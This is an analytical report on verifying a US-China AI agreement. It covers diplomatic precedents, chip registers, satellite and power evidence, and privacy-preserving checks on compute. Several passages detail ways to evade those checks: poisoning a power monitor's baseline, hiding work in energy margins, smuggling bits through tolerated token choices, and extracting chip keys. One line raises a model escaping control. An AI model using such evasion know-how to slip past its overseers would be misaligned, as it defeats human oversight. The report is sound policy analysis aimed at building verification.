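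*The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) offers several possible explanations. Xi may never have meant to keep the promise for long, or may have seen it as a personal understanding with Obama that ended when Trump took office. Or Chinese leaders may have counted the theft of technology with military uses as national security work. Obama and Xi had never said where commercial spying ended and security spying began, and the Trump administration blurred the line further by treating economic security as part of national security. Investigators could find the intrusions, but the agreement gave them no way to decide which ones broke it. The Shenzhen understanding has the same weakness because neither leader has defined human "involvement".

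### The Phase One purchases

The trade deal that the two countries signed in January 2020, known as Phase One, was much easier to check. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have bought at 2017 levels, for a total of $502.4 billion. It bought $288.8 billion, or 57%, according to The Wire China's *Bury the U.S.-China Trade Agreement* (2022). The total was lower than two years of purchases at the 2017 rate:

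502.4 − 200 = 302.4 billion dollars

China bought 39% of the vehicles and parts it had promised to buy, and 18% of the aircraft, engines and parts, according to GTR's *New data reveals failure of US-China phase one trade pact*.

Verification worked almost perfectly here because anyone could compare the trade statistics with the targets. The penalty was weak. The United States could threaten new tariffs, but most of Trump's earlier tariffs were still in force, which left less to add. It did not open a formal investigation into China's compliance until October 2025, almost four years after the purchasing period ended.

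The shortfall doesn't prove that Beijing acted in bad faith. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics considers the target unrealistic, according to his analysis in WITA's *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*. The additional purchases due in 2021 were more than 60% higher than those due in 2020, and American exporters had already lost many of their Chinese customers because of the trade war. The pandemic then disrupted trade. Bown estimates that American exports to China would have been 19% higher without the trade war and the deal, according to FreightWaves' *Grading Trump's China trade deal*. Chinese officials maintain that they honoured the agreement and that the United States did not.

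A limit on AI training would be easier for Beijing to carry out than the Phase One purchases, because forbidding a company to use its chips is easier than creating demand for aircraft. Phase One is therefore weak evidence that China would break such a limit, but better evidence that Washington might detect a breach and do little about it.

### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

Doubters also point to companies' past attempts to prove that their products were safe for another country to use. The longest was in Britain, where Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, had supplied national networks since the mid-2000s. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. The centre's engineers looked for weaknesses in the equipment and had access to Huawei's source code, the human-readable instructions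 from which software is built.

Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held British security clearances. In 2013 a parliamentary committee complained that the company was in effect policing itself. The government responded by giving GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, a leading role in choosing the centre's senior staff, and by creating an oversight board in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, which also included Huawei executives, civil servants and representatives of British telecoms companies. Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters every year and found no major concerns.

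The centre's engineers found 70 complete copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in the software for one mobile base station, according to the board's 2019 report. Some versions were old and had publicly known flaws, and an engineer who repaired one copy could easily miss another. British officials blamed poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had planted the defects.

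The board's reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020 offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks, partly because the engineers could not show that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for building its software was so complicated that they could not reliably rebuild the same program from the same source. They could have missed a change made after they read the code, however carefully they read it.

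In January 2020, the British government allowed Huawei a limited role in the country's 5G networks. The United States then restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. Huawei would have needed to redesign its products around other chips, and British officials said they could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July, the government banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove existing equipment by 2027.

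The checks had a technical limit, but a political decision in Washington led to the ban. The China Project's *Distrust but verify*, written by Cliff Kupchan and Paul Triolo in 2019, had recommended the British centre as a promising model. It also noted that verifying a hidden entry point in a 5G base station is very different from detecting the enrichment of weapons-grade uranium. One of the British difficulties would be smaller for AI, because inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights they had tested with that of the weights in use. They would still have to work out what the model could do, and they could not do that by reading the weights.

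### TikTok's offer to the US government

TikTok, the video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance, made a more ambitious offer to the United States. American officials feared that Beijing could force ByteDance to hand over Americans' data or change what the app showed them. In August 2022 the company submitted a draft agreement of about 90 pages. A separate American subsidiary, with directors approved by the US government, would have controlled American users' data. The American software company Oracle would have stored the data, inspected the source code and built the app from the code it had inspected, which would have avoided the problem Britain had with Huawei. The government could have ordered TikTok to shut down in the United States if it broke the terms.

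TikTok said that it had spent more than $2 billion on the plan, but its case weakened in December 2022, when its parent company, ByteDance, admitted that employees had obtained data on American journalists' accounts while trying to trace a leak.

The US government never accepted the offer. Its lawyers told a federal appeals court in 2024 that the code ran to two billion lines, that Oracle had estimated three years for a review, and that developers changed the code about a thousand times a day. To finish in three years, reviewers would have had to read about 1.8 million lines a day:

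2,000,000,000 ÷ (3 × 365) ≈ 1,830,000

A reviewer could concentrate on the parts that handle data and recommendations, so the task is smaller than the total amount of code suggests. But the government also argued that it could not trust ByteDance to comply, and code review would not have resolved that concern.

Congress settled the matter by forcing a change of ownership. A law passed in April 2024 required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in January 2025. Werbach notes that Beijing eventually accepted a transfer it had previously ruled out. On 22 January 2026, a joint venture took over American users' data and the security of the app. Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each own 15% of the venture, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the legal limit of 20%.

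The new company kept several of the old safeguards. Oracle holds the data and reviews the code, and the venture retrains the recommendation system on American users' data. The original plan never ran under a binding agreement, so nobody knows whether it would have caught a violation. Washington expected that plan to fail, then accepted similar checks once Americans had control. A treaty between two states can't rely on American control, because the United States can't insist on owning China's laboratories.

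### China's questions about the H20

Nvidia, an American company, faced the same kind of suspicion in July 2025. It had designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to comply with American export limits. Washington blocked sales in April, then told Nvidia in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the chip and submit supporting documents. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

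Nvidia denied that its chips had "backdoors" that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a hidden off switch would help hackers, who could eventually find it too. The regulator had published no technical evidence with its summons.

Chinese engineers could test the chips for suspicious behaviour, but they could not prove that a processor with tens of billions of transistors had no hidden function. Nvidia could not easily prove it either without revealing its designs. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, which also helped Chinese chipmakers, so their motives were as hard to separate as the American ones that Dong complains about. Politics seems to have decided the dispute before any public technical examination could settle it.

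A verification tool can look like a weapon. Location checks estimate where a chip is from how long its signals take to reach known servers, and they could help both governments confirm that chips are at declared sites. But if only American engineers design and control the checks, Beijing has good reason to expect them to be used for other purposes too.

### Chip controls up to November 2026

Chinese doubters can point to a long series of American decisions about what their country's companies may buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the latest rule by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, says the controls have expanded "in fits and starts" since October 2022.

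| Date | American decision | Effect on Chinese buyers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on the most advanced AI chips | Nvidia designed weaker versions for China |
| October 2023 | Tighter performance limits | Those versions were barred too, and Nvidia designed the H20 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Sales stopped |
| July 2025 | Assurance that H20 licences would follow | Sales could resume |
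| December 2025 | Permission for licensed sales of the H200 | A much stronger chip became available |
| November 2026 | Licences for overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Renting chips abroad became harder |

The November rule applies to exports of advanced chips for any data centre in the world that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800 units, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, 760 chips would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore affects customers far too small to train a frontier model quickly. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

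Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The stated aim is to stop Chinese companies from getting round the limits on shipments by renting the same chips abroad.

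The US rule on remote access to advanced chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. China's Foreign Ministry called it "typical economic coercion" that ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The September agreement on AI contained no promise about chips, so Washington did not break the published terms. But the Treasury, Bessent's own department, wrote the rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

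American officials see no contradiction in discussing shared dangers while protecting a lead, but the timing supports Beijing's suspicion that cooperation will not bring relief from the controls. The controls may also be losing some of their value as a bargaining tool, since a threat to cut off chips works as a guarantee only while China still needs them. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while they developed their own.

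### Distrust as a reason to verify

Supporters of verification answer that this distrust is the reason to have checks. Dong wants AI checks to be designed, as arms control checks were, for states that might try to evade them. Kupchan and Triolo called their proposal "distrust and verify". They wanted an international body with the power to inspect suspicious sites and punish violators. They also suggested requiring companies that failed transparency tests to pay a large deposit before supplying national infrastructure.

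This is a strong reply to Yang, who complains about pledges that nobody can monitor. But relying on a lead has a difficulty too. To enforce its chip controls, the United States has to know who owns the chips, who rents them and who controls the renters, often in countries where it can't send inspectors at will. Stan reports that American officials suspect Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, of passing on Nvidia chips. Washington therefore has to do much of the work of verification with or without an agreement, and without Chinese help if there is none.

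The reply is weaker when the checking government can simply ignore a good result. A party that opens its laboratories needs some confidence that passing the inspection will bring the promised benefit. Let k be the cost of opening up, b the benefit and s the chance that the other side accepts a clean result. Opening up is worthwhile only if:

s × b > k

If an inspection costs a company 2 and the company gains 10 when the US government accepts the result, the chance of acceptance must be above 20% for the inspection to be worthwhile. After what happened to TikTok, a Chinese company might think the chance is lower. Better inspection methods wouldn't change its mind unless they also made the US government more likely to accept the result.

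A treaty could help by stating in advance which tests count, who judges them, and what each side must do within a fixed number of days after a clean result. It could not stop Congress from passing a new law or Beijing from telling companies not to buy. Dong concedes that the two governments would still argue over where to draw red lines and whose data to use in the tests. They would have to settle these questions while each suspected the other of trying to win the technology race.

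## Could either country hide a large AI project?

A clean inspection shows only that the inspected sites obey the rules. The other government would still want to know whether its rival was running more chips somewhere else. Outsiders can't read logs or question staff at a site they don't suspect, so they have to look for signs that a large project can't easily avoid leaving, such as missing chips, waste heat, new power lines or an employee who talks. How strong these signs are depends mostly on the project's size.

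### The size of a secret training run

Suppose a treaty banned training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and a government wanted to complete one in 100 days. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and works at 40% of capacity would contribute:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ operations

The government would need about 29,000 of these chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other overhead, the site would need about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 37,000 American homes use. Other designs would have a larger or smaller footprint.

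| Design of the secret run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 100 days, H100s | 29,000 | 40 MW |
| The same, spread over 300 days | 9,600 | 14 MW |
| Newer chips, 2.5 times as fast and drawing 2 kW each | 12,000 | 23 MW |
| Huawei's Ascend 910C, about three-quarters as fast as an H100 | 38,000 | About 60 MW before cooling |
| Eight sites, with 30% more chips to make up for slower links | 4,700 at each site | 7 MW at each site |
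| A run of only 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty | 290 | 0.4 MW |

Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange updates, so companies usually put them side by side, but Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that a state could split a training run among sites of about 5,000 chips each. Even if that cost 30% more, a government that badly wanted the model could afford it. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centres around the world have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, so one of these seven-megawatt sites would not stand out.

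What negotiators can verify depends largely on the computing limit they choose. A single-site run of 10²⁶ operations needs an industrial building with its own substation, while a run of 10²⁴ would fit in an ordinary office block.

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. There are tens of thousands of data centres, and more than 80% of the electricity they use goes to work other than AI. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, and inspectors there could record each chip as it left. Owners would then report to a central register whenever they sold or moved a chip, and inspectors would check samples until the chips were destroyed.

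Sampling works well for chips on the register. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026, according to estimates in Cottier and Bye (2026), *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. A secret run on 38,000 of them would take about 4% of the total. If 4% of the registered chips were missing, inspectors who asked to see 100 chosen at random would very probably find at least one gap:

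1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

The inspectors would have to see all 100 at nearly the same time, or identify each one in a way the owner couldn't copy. Otherwise the owner could move chips from one inspected site to the next. Owners would also need to keep broken chips or prove that they had destroyed them, because otherwise they could explain any missing chips by saying they had failed and been thrown away.

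Chips that never reach the register are a harder problem. Millions are already in use, and no central record covers them. A government could set some aside before the register opened, or a factory could report less than it made. Investigators would then have to compare total production with total declared stocks, and a small error could hide the 29,000 chips in the example. Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so 29,000 is less than 2% of one year's shipments of one model.

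American investigators would find this comparison harder for Chinese chips. Washington can ask Nvidia for its sales records, but for Huawei's chips it has only outside estimates and whatever Beijing provides. An error of 5% in the total for Huawei's 910C would be enough to hide the whole secret run.

A shortage of memory currently makes it harder for China to produce AI chips in secret. These chips need high-bandwidth memory, a specialised type that China makes little of. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but that the gap will narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), another Epoch AI analysis, puts Huawei's total output of computing power at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. A secret Chinese production line would now have to take scarce memory from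 Huawei's known products or smuggle it in. Either might attract notice, though the shortage will be less of an obstacle by 2028.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

A register records where each chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. A server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make the signal travel faster, so a chip in Inner Mongolia can't appear to be in Virginia.

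The method can place a chip in a region but not in a particular building. An owner could also defeat it by extracting the key and putting it in another device, which would answer from the declared site while the real chip worked elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state with physical access to them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues are similarly cautious about security features built into chips, noting that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such features in 2024.

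Chips without the feature, including any that a government has kept off the register, won't respond to a location check. These checks are therefore better for confirming that declared chips have stayed where they belong than for finding hidden ones.

### Satellite images of Chinese and American sites

Data centres are easiest to identify from above while they are under construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists substations, rows of backup generators, and clusters of cooling towers with large circular fans as signs to look for. It mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, so the 40-megawatt example would be slightly too small. It also warns that ordinary images are poorly suited to finding a data centre whose location is unknown, because many data centres look like other industrial buildings.

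Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what analysts can learn when they do know the location. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs and estimated how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of equipment. Others nearby looked almost identical but had few cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Water vapour above the towers and coloured blurs from moving fans indicated that three of the four were running by August 2026.

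The images could not show which chips were inside, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from Huawei's estimated sales in the months before each building opened. They estimated that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

At 81,000 H100s, Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. The range spans 105,000 H100s, more than three times what the secret run needs. So even at a site that analysts have studied closely, satellite images could not reveal whether there were 29,000 more chips than the owner had declared. Epoch AI's analysts also used Huawei's documents and a local government announcement, which they would not have for a secret site.

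Gaps between observations are another weakness. Epoch AI's published timeline for Horinger has none between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, which is long enough for a 100-day run to begin and end. American intelligence agencies have their own satellites and can look far more often. Slow construction would also help them. Huawei's buildings at Horinger took about two years on average to go from the first work on the shell to nearly full operation, though a government that used existing buildings would give much less warning.

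Large American sites are easier to study because companies leave more public records. When the AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in Memphis, it had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, and the local utility had published the positions of two of the site's substations. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines by April 2025. Satellite images of the larger Colossus 2 suggested it had only 350 megawatts of cooling when its claimed capacity was one gigawatt, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

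Chinese analysts can use all of this, but the scale of American computing makes their task harder. Cottier and Bye estimate that Colossus 2 has about 14 times Horinger's computing power. Colossus 2 could complete the 10²⁶-operation run in two and a half days, or in 100 days with about 2.5% of its capacity. China could easily find the building, but it would need checks inside to detect the run.

### Heat and electricity

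A data centre stays warm day and night, which may distinguish it from a warehouse or an office. Scher and Thiergart think governments could use thermal images for this within a year. The Federation of American Scientists is less certain and lists the method as a subject for further research. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 metres, which should be enough to show warm roofs and cooling equipment.

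A government could hide the heat by putting the chips in a working factory or underground, and it could avoid drawing power from the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States has at least 100 naval reactors, each producing from tens to a few hundred megawatts of electricity. Even on the public grid, a seven-megawatt site would use less power than many factories. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the 40 megawatts in the example would fall to about 16 in two years.

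### Employees, spies and surprise visits

A secret project also needs people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues, and neither list is likely to include everyone who built or maintained the data centres. Suppose each of 287 people had a 0.2% chance of telling the other side. The chance that at least one would do so is about 44%:

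1 − 0.998²⁸⁷ ≈ 0.44

A government could reduce that risk by using a small team of people it trusted. If 50 people each had a 0.1% chance of revealing the project, the risk would be only about 5%. These calculations treat each person's decision as independent, but people who work together and believe in the project may all stay silent.

Baker and colleagues describe a formal whistleblower programme that both governments would accept. Employees would meet foreign or international officials regularly and in person, so that an employer couldn't quietly stop one of them from speaking. Employees could privately see some of what their employer had declared and say whether it was false, with rewards and anonymity to encourage them to report. To protect secrets, officials would ask only questions that the two sides had agreed in advance. The same officials could interview employees who had not come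 forward and check their accounts for inconsistencies.

The programme would be least useful for learning about a secret site, because a government would not send that site's staff to the meetings. It might still reach people on the edges of the project, such as a chip designer who noticed a missing shipment or an engineer whose colleagues moved to an unnamed employer. There will also be fewer people to ask as AI systems take over more of the research.

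Each government can use spies and intercepted messages without the other's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. But a government that uses intelligence to accuse a rival may have to reveal its source to convince other countries.

A challenge inspection at short notice could settle such a dispute. The suspected government might try to empty the building first, and it could remove 4,700 chips, or nearly 600 servers of eight chips each, in a few days. But inspectors would still find cooling and power equipment that the building's stated purpose didn't explain. The main limitation of an inspection is that someone must first identify the site.

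### Six layers and the chance of detection

Baker and colleagues group the strongest methods into six layers. Three use hardware: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to verify compliance on its own, so each has to cover hidden chips as well as declared ones.

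The hardware layers need extra measures to deal with hidden chips. One is to follow chips from the factory, as described above. Another is to build chips or sealed servers that stop working unless they regularly receive permission, so that a hidden group of them would soon be useless wherever it was. But whoever granted permission might be able to shut down another country's AI, which is close to what Chinese regulators feared from Nvidia's H20. Replacing existing chips would also be expensive. At $30,000 each, four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

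The two studies use different standards for readiness. Scher and Thiergart ask how soon a method could be in place if governments were as determined as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks. They rate a method "high" if they know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if fewer than 200 experts could probably overcome the obstacles in a year. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. Baker and colleagues ask whether a method could withstand a state trying to defeat it.

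| Evidence | A way round it | Scher and Thiergart | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register, with inspections | Keep chips off it from the start | High, under 1 year | Could be one of the main methods, but existing chips are a problem |
| Location checks by signal delay | Extract the chip's key | High, 2–4 years | Security features in current chips are probably not strong enough |
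| Ordinary and thermal satellite images | Use small, disguised or underground sites | High, under 1 year | A supplement only |
| Spies, whistleblowers and interviews | Use a small, loyal team | High, under 1 year | Three full layers, available soonest but of uncertain reliability |
| Visits to suspected secret sites | Keep the site from attracting suspicion | Not rated separately | A supplement only |
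| Sealed servers that control what chips do | Break the seal or plant a flaw in the design | Medium, 2–5 years | Could be one of the main methods after more research |

Satellites get a high rating in one column and a low one in the other because they already exist but are fairly easy to deceive. The studies agree more than the table suggests, since Scher and Thiergart also think searching for secret data centres should not be the main part of a verification system.

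Several weak methods can still add up to a strong one. If three independent methods each have a 30% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%:

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

That would be enough to deter cheating in the earlier example where the required chance was 40%, but just short of the 70% required when the gain from cheating was larger.

In practice, detection methods are rarely independent. A site under a military factory, run by a few dozen soldiers, might evade satellites, power analysis and whistleblowers all at once. If the cheater had a 40% chance of finding a disguise that defeated all three methods, the overall chance of detection would fall from 66% to 39%. Adding a fourth method that the same disguise could defeat would help little.

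Evading one detection method can also expose a project to another. To defeat the chip register, a state needs people to falsify factory records, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues give the example of a data centre built underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience with such work, so hiring one would create new witnesses.

A careful cheater will choose whichever route inspectors cover worst. If inspectors have a 66% chance of finding a hidden site and a 20% chance of noticing a banned run on rented foreign chips, the cheater will rent, and the chance of detection under the treaty will be close to 20%.

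### Rented chips abroad

A government that rents chips through front companies doesn't need to build anything. Chinese customers would have remote access through foreign cloud services to the equivalent of about one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in October by the Russian trade site ServerNews. The secret run would need about 3% of the 2026 figure, and the government could split the rental among several providers so that no single order looked unusual.

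Outsiders know little about this market. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* says that providers don't publish how much computing power Chinese customers use, if they track it, or, as far as its author knows, share it with the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that providers should have to identify their customers. Washington's November rule on overseas data centres may force many to do so, and may also make the 2027 forecast too high.

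Those records would reach American officials but not Chinese ones. Beijing would have the same reason to ask what American companies were running in the Gulf or South-East Asia. A bilateral agreement would need both countries' cloud companies to report large customers and the host countries to let someone check the reports.

### Cheaper training and the dispute over small sites

MIRI's draft estimates that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a secret project two years from now could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.1 × 10²⁵. That would take 3,200 H100s drawing 4.5 megawatts for 100 days. Newer chips would need less than two megawatts if efficiency kept improving at the recent rate.

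Baker and colleagues would still limit verification to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. A much lower threshold would intrude on ordinary businesses and eventually on people's home computers, and would require more precise methods than anyone has. They accept that no agreement can stop a given level of AI ability from spreading forever. They think verification should give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

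Scher and Thiergart set a stricter standard. They want checks to make a violation many times harder, for example by making a banned run take more than 100 times as long. In the example, the cheater could then hide fewer than 290 of the 29,000 chips it needed. The 16-H100 limit in MIRI's later draft, which Scher co-wrote, is similarly strict.

The dispute is mainly about what would happen if one violation succeeded. A system that caught most large projects would be worth having if a secret model gave its owner an advantage for a year. If the model could escape control and kill everyone, missing even one project would be unacceptable. The evidence on chip records and satellite images gives little reason to think that inspectors could find every group of a few hundred chips. Many such chips are already in private hands, and the number grows each year without a register.

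### Secret military and intelligence sites

Military and intelligence bases already have guards, vetted staff and often their own power supply, and they have a good reason to keep foreigners out. Scher and Thiergart note that a rule requiring each country to declare every large data centre would include those that run classified government networks. This is one of their reasons for counting chips, which would let inspectors account for most of a country's stock without entering every sensitive building.

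If a government kept the AI chips at a military base off the register, the other side would have to rely on its spies and satellites to identify the base, and on a challenge inspection to confirm the suspicion. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could count a refusal to cooperate as a violation, much as nuclear inspectors treat it as a warning sign. But both Washington and Beijing would want to keep inspectors out of some bases whether or not those bases held AI chips, so a refusal would reveal little unless inspectors could check for the chips without seeing the base's other secrets.

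## Could AI work be checked without giving away secrets?

A government that declares a data centre may still want to keep its contents secret from foreigners, including model weights, training data, customers' messages and, at some sites, military plans. An inspector who could read everything on the chips would know whether the operator was following the rules, but could also copy the model. Inspectors at a declared site therefore need to confirm a narrow claim without learning anything else. Finding undeclared sites is a separate problem.

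Engineers have concentrated on three claims an operator might make: that its chips run finished models and don't train new ones, that the model in use is the one that passed agreed tests, or that a training run followed agreed code and data. Sensors outside the chips may be enough to tell whether they are training models or running finished ones, but to check the code and data, someone has to repeat part of the training run.

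### Telling training from inference

When a chip trains a model, the electric current it draws rises and falls with each round of adjustments to the weights. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip answered requests, sat idle or trained a small model. A program that had learned only the patterns of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. An earlier program, which had learned from examples of training, detected only 43% of the training under one disguise that was missing from those examples.

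The monitor also caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests on a test day, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

An operator's best chance to cheat comes before monitoring starts, while inspectors are recording what permitted work looks like. Kimpson used 28 minutes of these recordings to set the monitor's alarm level, and found that adding 90 seconds of training to them made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor raised no alarms during permitted work, so nothing seemed wrong, and it still flagged undisguised training. To prevent this, inspectors would probably have to control the chips while making the recordings.

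Power readings are much worse at showing how much work a chip has done. The energy needed for one operation depends on the number format, the values and the voltage, all of which the operator chooses. If the declared work could plausibly use 80 to 100 units of energy, an operator could do it with 80 and use the other 20 for secret work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much work could be hidden this way on Nvidia's A100 chip in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, energy use alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a simpler number format that the chip processes twice as fast. Under the strictest extra conditions, which included repeating the declared work under observation, the figure fell to 5.9%.

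Even 5.9% is a lot of computing in a large data centre. If the same share applied to 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples, the operator could hide this much work in 100 days:

0.059 × 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000 ≈ 5 × 10²⁵ operations

That is 50 times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so power monitoring could support other evidence but could not enforce a low limit on its own.

Scher and Thiergart favour a physical restriction. Inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data freely among themselves but allow only a slow connection to the outside. A link that carries 10 megabytes a second can deliver a great deal of text, but it would take about 28 hours to send one terabyte of weight updates, and a large training run exchanges updates many thousands of times. The operator could still train a model small enough for one group to handle. At the speed assumed earlier, 128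 chips could perform about 4.4 × 10²³ operations in 100 days, which is below MIRI's limit. Compressing the updates would also weaken the restriction.

Power sensors and slow connections are the most promising methods for military sites because neither requires anyone to read what the chips are processing. A continuous power recording would still show when a base was unusually busy, perhaps before an operation, so a government might agree only to a device that kept its readings on site and sent out an alarm.

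### Recomputing a sample of the answers

Inspectors who know that a cluster is only running models still don't know which model it is running. Versions of the same model can differ even when nobody is cheating. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that offered the Chinese model Kimi K2. When the model used software tools, some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference copy.

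A digital fingerprint of the weights can show that the operator has the tested model on its machines, but not that this model is answering the requests. To establish that, inspectors could take some of the answers and see whether the tested model really produces them. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for MIRI, describes how two hostile states might do this:

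1. A device called a network tap sits on the cables between the AI chips and the outside world. It computes fingerprints of all the traffic and sends only the fingerprints to the foreign inspectors.
2. The operator keeps the traffic itself and writes a log of which model produced each answer and with what settings. It can't alter the traffic records later, because they would no longer match the fingerprints.
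3. The inspectors choose fingerprints at random. The operator then copies the matching traffic, log entries and model into a small, guarded cluster inside its own data centre, with no connection to the outside.
4. Computers supplied by the operator's country, the inspectors' country and a third party each repeat the calculation and compare the result with the recorded answer.
5. If the computers agree, the cluster releases a short verdict and nothing else.

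If the operator can't produce traffic that matches a fingerprint, it fails the check. A recorded answer that the computers can't reproduce is harder to interpret, because the cause might be a false log or a technical fault. If the computers disagree with one another, the cluster releases no verdict and the two sides investigate.

A commercial data centre's main secrets would stay in the building. But a military operator would have to load classified messages into a room containing a rival's computers, and might refuse however well it guarded the room.

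### Why honest machines disagree

Two honest computers can get different answers from the same model. AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. On a machine that keeps only three digits:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one system answered the same question 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the model was set to always choose the most likely next piece of text.

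One solution is to measure how much the checker's output differs from the operator's instead of requiring a perfect match. Models usually choose each piece of text, or token, partly at random. If the operator and the checker use the same random numbers, more than 98% of the tokens match, and where they differ there are usually only two or three plausible choices. The checker can then score how far each recorded token is from the one it would have chosen. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly when an operator had substituted a compressed version of the model. Small changes were harder to detect when the two sides used different Nvidia chips. A Chinese checker using Huawei chips might have to accept even larger differences.

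Any tolerance also gives the operator room to smuggle out information. If the operator could choose between two acceptable tokens in 2% of cases, it could hide one bit in each choice. A million tokens could then carry 20,000 hidden bits, about a page of text. Sending out a one-terabyte model this way would take 400 trillion tokens.

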